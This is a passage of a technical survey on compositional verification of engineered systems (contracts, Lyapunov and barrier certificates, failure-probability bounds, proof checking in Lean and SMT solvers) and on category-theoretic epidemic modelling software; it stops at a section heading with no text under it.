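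## Do contracts still work for continuous motion and random failure?

The water tank changes in one-minute steps, and its components always meet their guarantees. Cars and power grids change continuously, and real components sometimes fail. Contracts can cover both cases, but they then need numbers, such as how strongly one part can disturb another or how often a part fails. The numbers for the parts must also combine into a useful number for the whole system.

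### Stable parts, unstable whole

Let x and y measure how far two neighbouring machines have drifted from their set points, and suppose that

- dx/dt = −2x + ky
- dy/dt = −2y + kx

where k is the strength of the connection. If y stays at 0, x shrinks towards 0, and the same is true with x and y exchanged. Each part alone is therefore stable, whatever k is. When the parts are joined, the sum x + y changes at the rate (k − 2)(x + y). With k = 1 the sum shrinks and both machines settle. With k = 3 it doubles every 0.7 units of time.

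Engineers usually prove stability without solving the equations, by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a number computed from the state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For the first machine alone, x² is a Lyapunov function. For the joined machines with k = 1, x² + y² works because it falls at a rate of at least twice its own value.

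To prove stability from the parts, we need to know how each part responds to the other. Eduardo Sontag introduced a suitable property, input-to-state stability, in 1989. A system has it if the effect of its starting state fades and the lasting effect of its input is limited by the input's size. If |y| never exceeds b, the first machine satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| · e^(−2t) + (k/2) · b.

This is a contract that assumes a limit on y and guarantees a limit on x. The factor k/2 is the gain.

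A deviation of b in y causes a lasting deviation of at most kb/2 in x, which in turn causes one of at most k²b/4 in y. By the small-gain condition, a disturbance dies out if the product of the gains around the loop, k²/4, is below 1. The product is 0.25 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 3. In this example, the condition gives the exact limit, k = 2.

The condition can also reject a stable system, because a gain measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If k stays at 3 but the sign in the second equation is reversed, so that dy/dt = −2y − 3x, the gains are the same and the condition fails. Yet the machines settle, because each now counteracts the other's drift.

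### Certificates that compose like machines

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers put contracts of this kind into the language of lenses. A Moore machine is itself a lens, since its readout carries the state outward and its update carries an input inward. Capucci and Myers attach a yes-or-no condition to each set involved: φ to the states, α to the inputs and γ to the outputs. The machine has a certificate if two implications hold for every state s and input i:

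- φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(update(i, s))
- φ(s) implies γ(readout(s))

A safe state stays safe while the inputs satisfy the assumption, and its output satisfies the guarantee. The machine is a lens between sets with conditions attached, rather than between plain sets, exactly when it meets these two requirements.

For the water tank, φ requires a level between 44 and 58 litres. The assumption α may depend on the current output as well as the input, so it can require a draw of 0 to 4 litres, with the pump on below 48 litres and off at 52 or above. The table of levels we checked earlier then establishes the first implication. The second holds because the output is the level.

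The wiring is a lens too, with an outward map f and an inward map g, and it needs its own certificate. Write α and γ for the combined assumptions and guarantees of the components, and α′ and γ′ for those of the whole. For every component output o and outer input i′:

- γ(o) and α′(f(o), i′) imply α(o, g(i′, o))
- γ(o) implies γ′(f(o))

By the composition rule, if the components and the wiring between them all have certificates, so does the whole system. If we put the tank's sensor and controller into the wiring, the first implication requires the controller to switch the pump in line with the tank's assumption despite a sensor error of up to 2 litres. The second requires the range from 44 to 58 to lie within 0 to 100. The engineer also has to check that the tank starts in a safe state, since the certificate only shows that safe states lead to safe states.

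Another rule carries a certificate back along a simulation, from a simpler machine to a more detailed one. If a map m translates the detailed machine into the simpler one, and the simpler one has a certificate for φ, then the detailed one has a certificate for "m(s) satisfies φ". The assumption and guarantee carry back in the same way. For example, we earlier represented two tanks by one large tank that holds their total. A proof that the large tank stays between 80 and 120 litres also proves that the pair's total stays in that range, though it is not a proof about either tank's own level.

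### Random steps and rates of change

Both rules extend to differential equations and to partially observed Markov processes, which are random machines whose readout may reveal only part of the state. The update returns a rate of change for a differential equation and a probability distribution for a Markov process, and the modeller has to define what makes such a result safe.

The simplest definition of a safe distribution is one that gives every unsafe state probability 0, but this excludes any component that fails once in a thousand steps. Allowing each component a failure probability of 0.001 doesn't fit the same rules, because two independent components that both meet this limit can together fail with a probability of almost 0.002, which breaks it. Capucci and Myers name partially observed Markov decision processes as the example they most want to develop further.

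For differential equations, they replace the yes-or-no conditions with numbers and the implications with inequalities. The condition on states becomes a Lyapunov function φ, and for every state x and input a,

- α(a) + λ(φ(x)) ≥ dφ/dt + φ(x)
- φ(x) ≥ γ(readout(x))

The function λ is the slack, the part of the decay that the certificate does not require. When systems are joined, their slacks add. The joined system is input-to-state stable, at least near its resting point, if the remaining decay, φ − λ(φ), still increases without limit as φ does.

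For the two machines, with φ = x², the right-hand side of the first inequality is −3x² + 2kxy, which is never more than k²y²/3. Each machine therefore has a certificate with α(y) = k²y²/3 and no slack. Connecting them in a loop uses up slack equal to k²/3 times the total. For k = 1 this is one third of the total, which leaves enough to prove stability, but for k = 3 it is three times the total, which is too much.

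For k between about 1.73 and 2, the joined machines are stable, but these certificates fail to prove it. If we measure time in units half as long, the first equation becomes dx/dt = −x + (k/2)y, the loop uses slack of only k²/4, and the proof works for k up to 2. A composed proof can therefore fail because of a choice someone made for a component before it was joined to another.

The slack doesn't fit the general theory of certified lenses, so Capucci and Myers built this case separately. They leave model-checking software that uses their rules to future work. They also plan to cover requirements beyond safety, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", using supermartingales, which are quantities that never rise on average.

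### Learned controllers in large networks

Software that composes stability certificates already exists in control engineering. A line of cars has string stability if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from car to car. Without it, one driver's light braking can become a traffic jam further back. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train neural networks as controllers and as Lyapunov functions, one for each agent i. The agents have to satisfy

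Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ · Vⱼ(now) + ψ · |dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and the gains γᵢⱼ for each agent add up to at most 1 − ε.

To prove that this is enough, let V be the largest of the Vᵢ. At each step V becomes at most (1 − ε)V plus the largest disturbance term, so in the long run it can't exceed that term divided by ε. The number of agents doesn't appear in the bound. The two machines from the start of this section give a small check. With time steps of 0.1, the new x is roughly 0.8x + 0.1ky, so the gains add up to 0.9 for k = 1 and 1.1 for k = 3.

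Dividing by ε can make the bound loose. If the gains add up to 0.99 instead of 0.9, the permitted deviation is ten times as large, even if the real system hardly moves.

The software trains the networks, a verifier searches for states that break the inequality, and the software adds those states to the training data and trains again. Training and verifying every agent separately took about half an hour for 10 vehicles, but exceeded a four-hour limit for 50 vehicles, for 6 drones and for 10 inverters, the devices that feed power into a small grid. Zhou and colleagues then checked only one representative of each group of agents with the same dynamics and pattern of neighbours. This took 17 to 21 minutes for 50 vehicles, for 20 drones and for 50 inverters.

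Going from 10 to 50 vehicles added almost no time because the added vehicles were copies of ones already checked, so the saving would be smaller if all 50 were different. Another theorem makes it possible to verify a range of vehicle parameters by checking only the corners of the range, provided the dynamics depend linearly on the parameters and the Lyapunov functions are convex.

In simulation, a large, slow disturbance grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one car to the next under the original controller. The factor was 1.12 under an earlier method with compositional certificates and 0.993 under the new one. Even a factor slightly above 1 matters, because a disturbance amplified by 1.12 at every car would triple over ten cars. To cover the gap between the learned model of a car and the real car, the proof includes a safety margin whose size depends on an assumed limit on how abruptly the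 real car can respond.

*From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) also combines certificates through a small-gain condition, and it doesn't need the network to be symmetric. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) addresses delays, and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) addresses reaching a goal while avoiding danger.

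### Component proofs for robots and trains

Many machines combine continuous motion with sudden decisions by software. Differential dynamic logic describes such hybrid systems as short programs that may contain loops, choices and differential equations. The formula

A → [p]B

states that if A is true at the start, B is true after every possible run of the program p. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, added components to it. Each component has a control program, differential equations for its motion, and ports through which it exchanges values with others.

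Their main example is a robot that takes speed advice from a remote control and must not drive into a moving obstacle. Suppose the obstacle moves at no more than 1 metre per second, the advised speed is 2 metres per second, and the robot's controller runs at least every half second. The robot follows the advice only if the obstacle is more than (2 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres ahead, and otherwise it stops.

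The obstacle has what Müller and colleagues call a rate contract, which guarantees that its position changes between two readings by no more than its top speed times the elapsed time. The robot's proof uses this limit in place of the obstacle's differential equation. Each component needs a proof that it meets its contract, and each connection needs a proof that the sender's guarantee implies the receiver's assumption. For example, an output of at most 5 can feed an input that assumes at most 10, but not one that assumes at most 2. A theorem then implies that the whole system is safe.

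Now suppose the position sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. Two readings half a second apart may differ by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres, but the robot's contract assumes at most 0.5, so the compatibility check fails. The engineer has to change the robot's assumption and controller and prove the robot safe again. The proofs for the obstacle and the remote control still hold. The system proof establishes only that the robot never collides with the obstacle while moving, so a person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

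KeYmaera X builds the proof of the whole from the component proofs automatically. Müller and colleagues compared this with proving each system in one piece:

| System | Time, by component | Time, in one piece | Manual steps, by component | Manual steps, in one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remote-controlled robot | 3 min | 32 min | 0 | 0 |
| European train control | 15 min | 4 h 15 min | 0 | 0 |
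| robot avoiding an obstacle on a plane | 12 min | 15 min | 31 | 96 |
| adaptive cruise control | 13 min | 9 min | 50 | 131 |

In the train system, a control centre sends speed limits to a train. In the cruise control system, one car follows another. Proving the cruise control system component by component took longer than proving it as a whole, partly because the contracts add variables to a small model, but it required less than half as much manual work. All four systems have only two or three components, so the results don't show how the method performs on large systems.

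Müller, Mitsch and Platzer published a component-based method for traffic networks in 2015. Its contracts keep each value within a fixed range, which suits traffic flow. Such contracts would confine the robot and the obstacle to fixed areas known in advance. A rate contract allows both to move freely, but requires keeping track of time.

### Adding up failure probabilities

A probabilistic contract limits how often a component breaks its guarantee while its assumption holds. If a system needs all three of its components, and each fails with probability at most 0.001, the system fails with probability at most 0.003. This holds however the failures depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Suppose each component fails with probability exactly 0.001. If the failures are independent, the system fails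 with probability 0.002997, so the bound is almost exact. If the components always fail together, that probability is 0.001, and the bound is three times too high.

With 1,000 such components, the sum reaches 1 and the bound is useless, although the probability of at least one failure would be 63 percent if failures were independent. Long chains therefore need very reliable components.

Redundancy is a harder case. Suppose two sensors each fail with probability 0.001 and the system needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 0.000001. If they are not, that probability can be as high as 0.001, and the second sensor then adds nothing. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which figure is right.

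A model of the shared causes can narrow this range. Suppose both sensors use one power supply, which fails with probability 0.0001, and each sensor otherwise fails independently with probability 0.0009. Each sensor still fails about once in a thousand uses, but both fail together with probability 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001. This is a tenth of the worst case but a hundred times the probability for independent sensors, and almost all of it comes from the power supply.

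A formal model can also contain an easily missed assumption of independence. If two sensors in a model make separate random choices and each works with probability 0.999, the model gives a probability of 0.999999 that at least one works, which is the figure for independent failures. A shared power supply affects the result only if the modeller includes it.

### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can prove little about a camera that relies on a neural network, but they can test it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulated tests, Lean proofs and manufacturers' guarantees for different components into one bound. A program in the probabilistic language Scenic describes the surroundings, so a claim such as "fails in at most 0.1 percent of cases" refers to a definite distribution of cases.

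One of their two case studies is an emergency braking system for cars. It estimates the distance to the car ahead by taking the median of three sensor readings. The radar has a guaranteed accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser has one if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it either is one of the two accurate readings or lies between them. This case needs a proof but no tests, so all the tests can cover the remaining conditions.

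Suppose, for example, that both guarantees apply on 80 percent of drives. As before, 10,000 simulated runs without a failure support a bound of about 0.0003 at 95 percent confidence. If the runs are spread over all conditions, that bound applies to the whole system. If all 10,000 cover the difficult 20 percent, the bound for the whole system is 0.2 × 0.0003 = 0.00006, which is five times as strong. For both the braking system and a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same computing budget. These guarantees depend on the sensor manufacturers being right.

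### Measuring dependence

Independence is especially doubtful when two components are copies of the same AI model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of AI agents, in which the first agent hands its work to the second. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which at least one failed. At that rate, if each agent failed on 10 percent of all tasks, both would fail on about 9.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent.

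Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent depends on what the first one gives it. But giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the overlap, so sharing a model also contributes. Whether the different model came from the same company or another one made no significant difference.

Adding up failure probabilities avoids assuming that failures are independent, but the resulting bound may guarantee nothing. If four agents run in sequence and each succeeds 70 percent of the time, independence gives the whole chain a success rate of 24 percent. The four failure probabilities add up to 120 percent, so without independence the guaranteed success rate is zero. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence is also unsafe. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that if the model has the wrong form, more data can narrow the estimate around a wrong value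 until the stated bound excludes the true one.

Their own method measures how often agents succeed or fail together. If two agents each fail on 30 percent of tasks, at least one of them fails on between 30 and 60 percent. If tests show that both fail on 20 percent, then at least one fails on exactly 30 + 30 − 20 = 40 percent. Four agents have 16 combinations of success and failure, and a few measurements don't determine the probabilities of them all. The method therefore searches for the probabilities that make the whole chain least reliable while still fitting the measurements within their sampling error.

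On data from a four-stage system, the guaranteed success rate was about 25 percent with ten such measurements and 41 percent with fourteen. An engineer has to run the agents together to take these measurements, and after replacing one agent, has to repeat every joint measurement that involved it.

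## What does the machine check, and what must still be trusted?

When engineers say that a computer has checked a model, they may mean any of four things:

- **Well-formedness:** every expression is legal in the language. A tank model that adds a level to the word "on" fails.
- **Fit at the interfaces:** each part can accept what its neighbours send. An output in litres wired to an input in metres fails.
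- **Certificate:** the evidence proves a stated claim about the model. The claim that the original tank never rises above 55 litres fails, because the level can come close to 58.
- **Formal semantics:** someone has written the language's semantics as definitions in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (the new name of Coq). The computer can then check theorems about the language itself, for example that its rule for joining parts is correct.

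The language families differ in which of these they offer:

| Family | Well-formedness | Fit at the interfaces | Certificates | Formal semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelica | compiler | matching connectors | no, it simulates | no, the standard is in prose |
| SysML v2 | conformance checkers | types of ports | after translation to other tools | for parts of the language, in Isabelle and Lean |
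| wiring and string diagrams | yes | types of wires | proofs that two diagrams are equal | for finite kernels |
| probabilistic programs | compiler | ordinary data types | bounds, from some tools | for small languages and part of Stan |
| contracts | yes | guarantees imply assumptions | yes, in provers such as KeYmaera X | for the basic algebra, in Coq |

For neural networks, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides all four in Lean. The size of every array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network that feeds three outputs into a layer with four inputs. Each network also has a defined meaning as a function, which the software uses to run the network and to check bounds on it.

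A formal semantics can contain mistakes that a proof assistant cannot detect. For example, the machine-checked definition of a Markov category is missing copying laws.

### Why certificates are hard to find and cheap to check

Consider a random walk on the whole numbers that goes up by 1 with probability 1/3 and down by 1 with probability 2/3. It starts at 3, and reaching 10 counts as an accident. Simulation can't settle how likely an accident is, because most walks drift downwards forever and never give a final answer. The function V(x) = 2^(x−10) does settle it:

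1. V is never negative, and V(10) = 1.
2. At the start, V(3) = 2^(−7) = 1/128.
3. A step up doubles V and a step down halves it, so the average next value is (1/3) · 2V(x) + (2/3) · V(x)/2 = V(x).

V never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at v ever reaches c with probability at most v/c. Here v = 1/128 and c = 1, so the chance of an accident is at most 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

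To prove the inequality, we stop the walk when it reaches 10, or after n steps if it hasn't. Stopping doesn't raise the average of V, so it is still at most 1/128. V is 1 on every walk that reached 10 and at least 0 on the others, so its average is at least the probability of reaching 10 within n steps. That probability is therefore at most 1/128 for every n, and so also without a time limit.

Checking V took one line of algebra. One way to find V is to try functions of the form b^(x−10) with b above 1. These pass step 3 if b/3 + 2/(3b) ≤ 1, which means b can be at most 2. The check therefore fails for b = 3, while b = 1.5 passes but proves only a bound of 5.9 percent. The best choice is b = 2, which happens to give the exact probability.

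This search had one unknown number, but a model of a power grid may need a function of dozens of variables, and nobody knows in advance what form it should take. Even in two dimensions, the natural guess of a polynomial can fail. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a new result by Liu and Fitzsimmons, who found a stable polynomial system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) propose getting certificates from reinforcement learning, which already estimates a value for every state, in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. They study claims that something good keeps happening. If the reward is suitable and the controller satisfies the claim, the highest possible value minus the current state's value is a supermartingale. So far they have tested this on a small, finite grid world.

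### Barrier functions and solver proofs

For systems without randomness, the usual safety certificate is a barrier function. It is at least zero on every starting state, negative on every unsafe state, and increasing over time wherever it equals zero, so the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

In an example from Cao and colleagues, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller and the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂². It remained to prove the three conditions above and that the controller stays within its limits. SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values satisfy a list of constraints, proved three of these four conditions. The remaining one, that the barrier rises, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time after 30 seconds. A language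 model then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

This combination solved 81 of 105 problems. Of those 81 certificates, solvers alone could verify 59 and Lean alone could verify 64. When they succeeded, the solvers took a few seconds per system and Lean took 9 to 11 minutes, including the language model's search for a proof. Of the 51 problems that older tools support, those tools verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those 19 certificates passed when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions. In four of the eight that failed, the solver had answered only up to a numerical tolerance.

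Solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions for the 81 certificates, and LLM2Cert accepts their results without checking them. To prove a condition, it has the solver search for a counterexample and treats the answer "unsatisfiable" as proof that none exists. Solvers are large programs and have bugs, so some can also write out a proof for a smaller program to check.

Alethe is a common format for such proofs. *PICID* (2025) describes an Alethe proof as a list of assumptions and steps. Each step applies a named rule to earlier lines, and the last one derives a contradiction. Isabelle can rebuild these proofs in its own logic, and Rocq can rebuild some of them. The widely used checker Carcara takes much less time to audit than a solver, but nobody has formally verified it. LFSC is an older format whose checker takes the proof rules as input, so one small program can check proofs in many logics.

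In practice these proofs often have gaps. The solver cvc5's own proof format has more than 662 rules, and *Lean-SMT* (2025) can translate about 200 of them into Lean. *crush* (2026) is a more recent tool for turning solver results into Lean proofs. On conditions from several program-verification projects, replaying Alethe proofs worked for 241, and Lean-SMT worked for 431. Most of the replay failures occurred because cvc5 had reached an answer but couldn't produce a complete Alethe proof of it. When crush also used the solver's result to guide a new proof search in Lean, the total rose to 693.

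### Checking a learned function over a whole region

A neural network can also serve as a barrier function or a supermartingale. Testing it at a million points isn't enough, because it may violate a required condition between them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier covers every point. For a whole box of states, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the computation on each piece.

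Suppose the condition is x² − x + 1 > 0 for x between 0 and 1. On the whole interval, x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the expression is at least 0, which doesn't prove the strict inequality. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the lower half of the interval and 0.25 on the upper half, which completes the proof. The real verifier uses tighter bounds and handles tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

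What limits the method is the number of boxes, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, as joint states do with the number of components. Running times in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) show the effect. Its software trains a neural supermartingale to prove that a controller reaches its goal and avoids danger with high probability:

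| State variables | Probability proved | Average time, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9999% | 1 to 3 minutes |
| 3 | 99.99% or more | 7 to 9 minutes |
| 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

Later work handles somewhat larger systems. On a quadrotor with six state variables, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares several checkers for verifying that the function decreases. One took about eight minutes, and another hadn't finished after six hours. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) finds polynomial certificates for a random system with eight variables by solving a sequence of smaller problems, because solving everything at once ran out of memory.

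Some much larger systems can be certified because they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers the next state. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified two such systems, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. If higher states are also more dangerous, the top corner of a box of states is its worst case, so checking that corner covers the whole box. The water tank with its controller isn't monotone, because if the sensor is exact and nobody draws water, a level of 49 rises to 55 while a level of 50 stays at 50. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their software doesn't check that the system it is given is monotone.

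Splitting the check by component also helps. For networks with delays, *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* reports that checking the whole network directly took more than five hours in every test, and that checking local pieces over a reduced range of delays made it practical to check large networks.

### What stays trusted

Lean's kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects every Lean proof, and a bug in it could let a false theorem through. A proof can also rest on an extra axiom or a placeholder, so LLM2Cert rejects proofs that contain either.

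Translating a network into the checker can introduce errors. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a common file format and verify the exported file. George and colleagues point out that the export may record only the operations from one particular run and miss a branch the network takes on other inputs. Two programs may also treat the edges of an image differently. In either case, the certificate applies to a different network from the one in use. TorchLean avoids the export by using one definition of the network throughout, but its proofs don't cover its fast GPU code.

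**Floating-point arithmetic.** Most proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1,000,000 to 0.01 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. Subtracting 1,000,000 from itself and then adding 0.01 gives 0.01. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) observes that the order of such operations can vary with the hardware, so the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the one in the proof.

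Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used floating-point rounding to defeat a formally verified certifier, which is meant to guarantee that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. Murray added a million to each value in one layer of a digit-recognition network and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. A search on the unmodified networks found no such failures at the usual distances, so the practical danger to ordinary networks seems small unless someone tampers with the weights. Murray's own certifier allows for rounding, and Rocq has checked the theory behind it, given some listed axioms about matrices, but the Python program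 that runs it is unverified.

**The specification and the model** must still be trusted. If the random walk actually goes up with probability 0.4, the chance of reaching 10 is (2/3)⁷, or 5.9 percent. That is more than seven times the certified bound, even though the proof is correct. The looser certificate with b = 1.5 would still have held, because it passes the check for every upward probability from 0 to 0.4. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and it wants tools that help people audit them.

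### Checking again after a change

Checking a certificate takes little computation, so an old one is worth trying on a new model. If new measurements raise the walk's upward probability from 1/3 to 0.35, the certificate with b = 2 fails, but the one with b = 1.5 still passes, so no new search is needed.

ARIA's thesis describes a database that would do this routinely. It would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, with certificates next to the models they certify. A "proof-aware write" is a change that the database accepts only if a valid proof comes with it. Checking would be incremental, so a new fact wouldn't require rechecking everything. Many AI agents could work on their own copies and merge them later. In a February 2025 call, ARIA asked for software that could check several kinds of evidence, including Alethe proofs, neural barrier certificates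 and Lean proofs.

Such a database would differ most from Git in how it merges changes. Suppose the water tank holds 62 litres. With a pump of 6 litres a minute and a sensor error of 2 litres, the level stays below 58 litres. One engineer installs a sensor with an error of 5 litres, and another installs a pump of 9 litres a minute. Either change alone raises the limit to 61 litres, which is safe, but together they allow almost 64 litres and the tank can overflow. Git would merge the changes without reporting a conflict because they are on different lines. In ARIA's design, the merge would fail and identify the constraint it violates.

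Existing tools do parts of this. Lean's build system checks only the files that changed and those that depend on them, though a change to a basic definition can affect nearly everything. With contracts, engineers can keep the proofs of components whose contracts still hold, as in KeYmaera X. When the software in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* splits a box, it checks only the new, smaller boxes. This works only while the networks stay fixed, because retraining the controller can change its output everywhere, and the software must then check every box again.

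## What category-theoretic modelling software exists, and what has been modelled with it?

Two main families of software implement the theory of wiring diagrams. AlgebraicJulia is a collection of packages for Julia programmers, and CatColab is a web application for people who prefer not to program. The Topos Institute, a non-profit that researches applied category theory, develops CatColab and much of AlgebraicJulia. Most of the published models built with this software describe epidemics, and some describe physical systems.

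### From a wiring diagram to equations

The foundation of AlgebraicJulia is Catlab, a general library for category theory. AlgebraicPetri builds on it to handle Petri nets. To build the earlier model of infection and hospital care, a user first writes each net as a list of places and transitions:

```
infection = LabelledPetriNet([:S, :I],
    :infect => ((:S, :I) => (:I, :I)))
hospital = LabelledPetriNet([:I, :H, :R],
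    :admit => (:I => :H), :recover => (:H => :R))
```

The user then marks the places that each net exposes and writes the wiring diagram as a list of boxes and the variables they touch:

```
@relation (S, I, H, R) begin
    infection(S, I)
    hospital(I, H, R)
end
```

A function called `oapply` applies the diagram to the two nets and returns the joined net.

Catlab stores each net as a database with four tables, for places, transitions, input arcs and output arcs. To join the nets, it combines their tables, replaces the two rows for "infected" with one, and redirects their arcs to it. The result has four places, three transitions, four input arcs and four output arcs. The software applies the law of mass action to these tables, subtracting a transition's rate for each input arc and adding it for each output arc. This gives the same four equations as before, and an ordinary solver can run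 the simulation.

According to *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, the main advantage over hand-written simulators is that a small change to the model needs only a small change to the code. Adding a transition takes one line in the net, while in a hand-written simulator it may mean changing several equations and any analysis code that mentions the affected variables. The paper doesn't measure how much time this saves.

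### Types for epidemic models

AlgebraicPetri can also check a net against a simpler net that serves as a type system. The type system for infectious diseases has a single place, "person", and three transitions: a meeting between two people, a change of disease status, and a change of group, such as entering quarantine. The user assigns each transition of the model to one of these three, and the arcs have to match. A second type system, for insect-borne diseases, has separate places for hosts and insects. It rejects a transition in which one mosquito infects another.

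In the first type system, every transition takes in as many people as it returns, so the total population of any model that passes the check is constant. The assignment is a small certificate of this invariant, which a computer can check by looking at each arc once. It proves that a town of 1,000 people never has more than 1,000 in hospital, but it can't show that 100 beds are enough. The check also can't detect a reversed arrow, so a transition mistakenly drawn from "recovered" to "infected" would pass.

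Types also let the software combine a disease model with a scheme for dividing the population into groups, a step epidemiologists call stratification. The software pairs every place in one net with every place of the same type in the other, and does the same for transitions. A model of susceptible, infected and recovered people has three places and five transitions, three of which only allow a change of group. A quarantine scheme has two places and five transitions. The combined model has 3 × 2 = 6 places and nine transitions: one infection, two recoveries and six moves into or out of quarantine.

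Combining two nets saves no work when it takes ten transitions to produce nine, but it does for larger models. For example, a vaccination model with four kinds of infection and three changes of status has seven transitions. An age scheme with ten groups that all mix has 110, of which 100 are for kinds of meeting and ten are for changes of status. Combining the two nets turns these 117 transitions into a model with 4 × 100 + 3 × 10 = 430.

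The parts are also reusable. An earlier study by Citron and colleagues combined three disease models with two travel models, adjusting each combination by hand. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* reproduces the structure of four of these six combinations from two disease nets and two travel nets.

### What the epidemic models showed

The best-known test came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Halter and Patterson, two of the software's developers, used Petri nets to rebuild part of COEXIST, which Baez describes as the UK's main COVID model (*Compositional epidemiological modeling using structured cospans*, 2020). COEXIST is large for a Petri net, with hundreds of places and transitions. The work showed that the software could express a realistic model, but it did not test whether the rebuilt model would have helped the officials who relied on the original.

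A later paper, *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, builds a vaccination model from three nets: one for unvaccinated people, one for vaccinated people and one for contact between the two. The combined model has five places and seven transitions. The paper fits it to real data, five months of COVID-19 infections in the US state of Georgia, but the fitted initial population is wrong by a factor of about ten. The paper presents this error as a reason to revise one of the parts, which the software makes easy. It also calculates which rates most affect the share of people who aren't infectious, but because the population error is so large, those figures illustrate the software and shouldn't guide policy.

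The paper's malaria example shows how composition lets a modeller swap one part and leave the others alone. One part describes recovery in people, another the death of infected mosquitoes, and a third the bites that pass the parasite between them. The paper tries three versions of the third part:

- In the simplest, new infections are proportional to the number of infected mosquitoes or people, and the disease dies out.
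- In the second, the Ross–Macdonald model, infection slows as fewer people and mosquitoes are left to infect. The equations settle at about 1,630 infected people out of 2,000 and 270 infected mosquitoes out of 1,000.
- The third adds the parasite's incubation time in mosquitoes and settles at the same levels.

The paper correctly concludes that the simplest version doesn't fit what people observe, since the disease in that version can almost never level off. But the simulation is a poor argument for this, because the disease disappears in the plot due to the choice of constants, although the software joined the parts correctly each time. In the code for the simplest version, each infected mosquito infects 0.0000825 people a day, whereas in the Ross–Macdonald version it infects 0.165 at the start of an outbreak, or 2,000 times as many. The rate at which people infect mosquitoes is also 1,000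 times too low. With matching rates, the disease in the simplest version would grow without limit.

### Stock-flow diagrams

AlgebraicPetri's equations assume mass action, under which doubling both the susceptible and infected populations quadruples the rate of new infections. An epidemiologist may prefer the formula βSI/N, where N is the total population, so that doubling the whole population only doubles the rate. Many epidemiologists draw such models as stock-flow diagrams. A stock is an amount, such as the number of infected people, and a flow moves people between stocks at a rate given by any formula the modeller chooses.

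*Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (2022) introduced StockFlow, a package that joins stock and flow diagrams at shared stocks and turns them into differential equations. Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) points out that the picture modellers usually draw leaves out the formulas, so it doesn't determine the equations. StockFlow stores the formulas with the diagram. Its browser interface, ModelCollab, was meant to let teams work on one diagram together, but by 2023 it had fallen behind the package in features.

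A stock-flow diagram can have more than one interpretation. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes a stochastic interpretation in which people move between stocks one at a time, at an average rate set by the flow's formula.

### Physics in Decapodes

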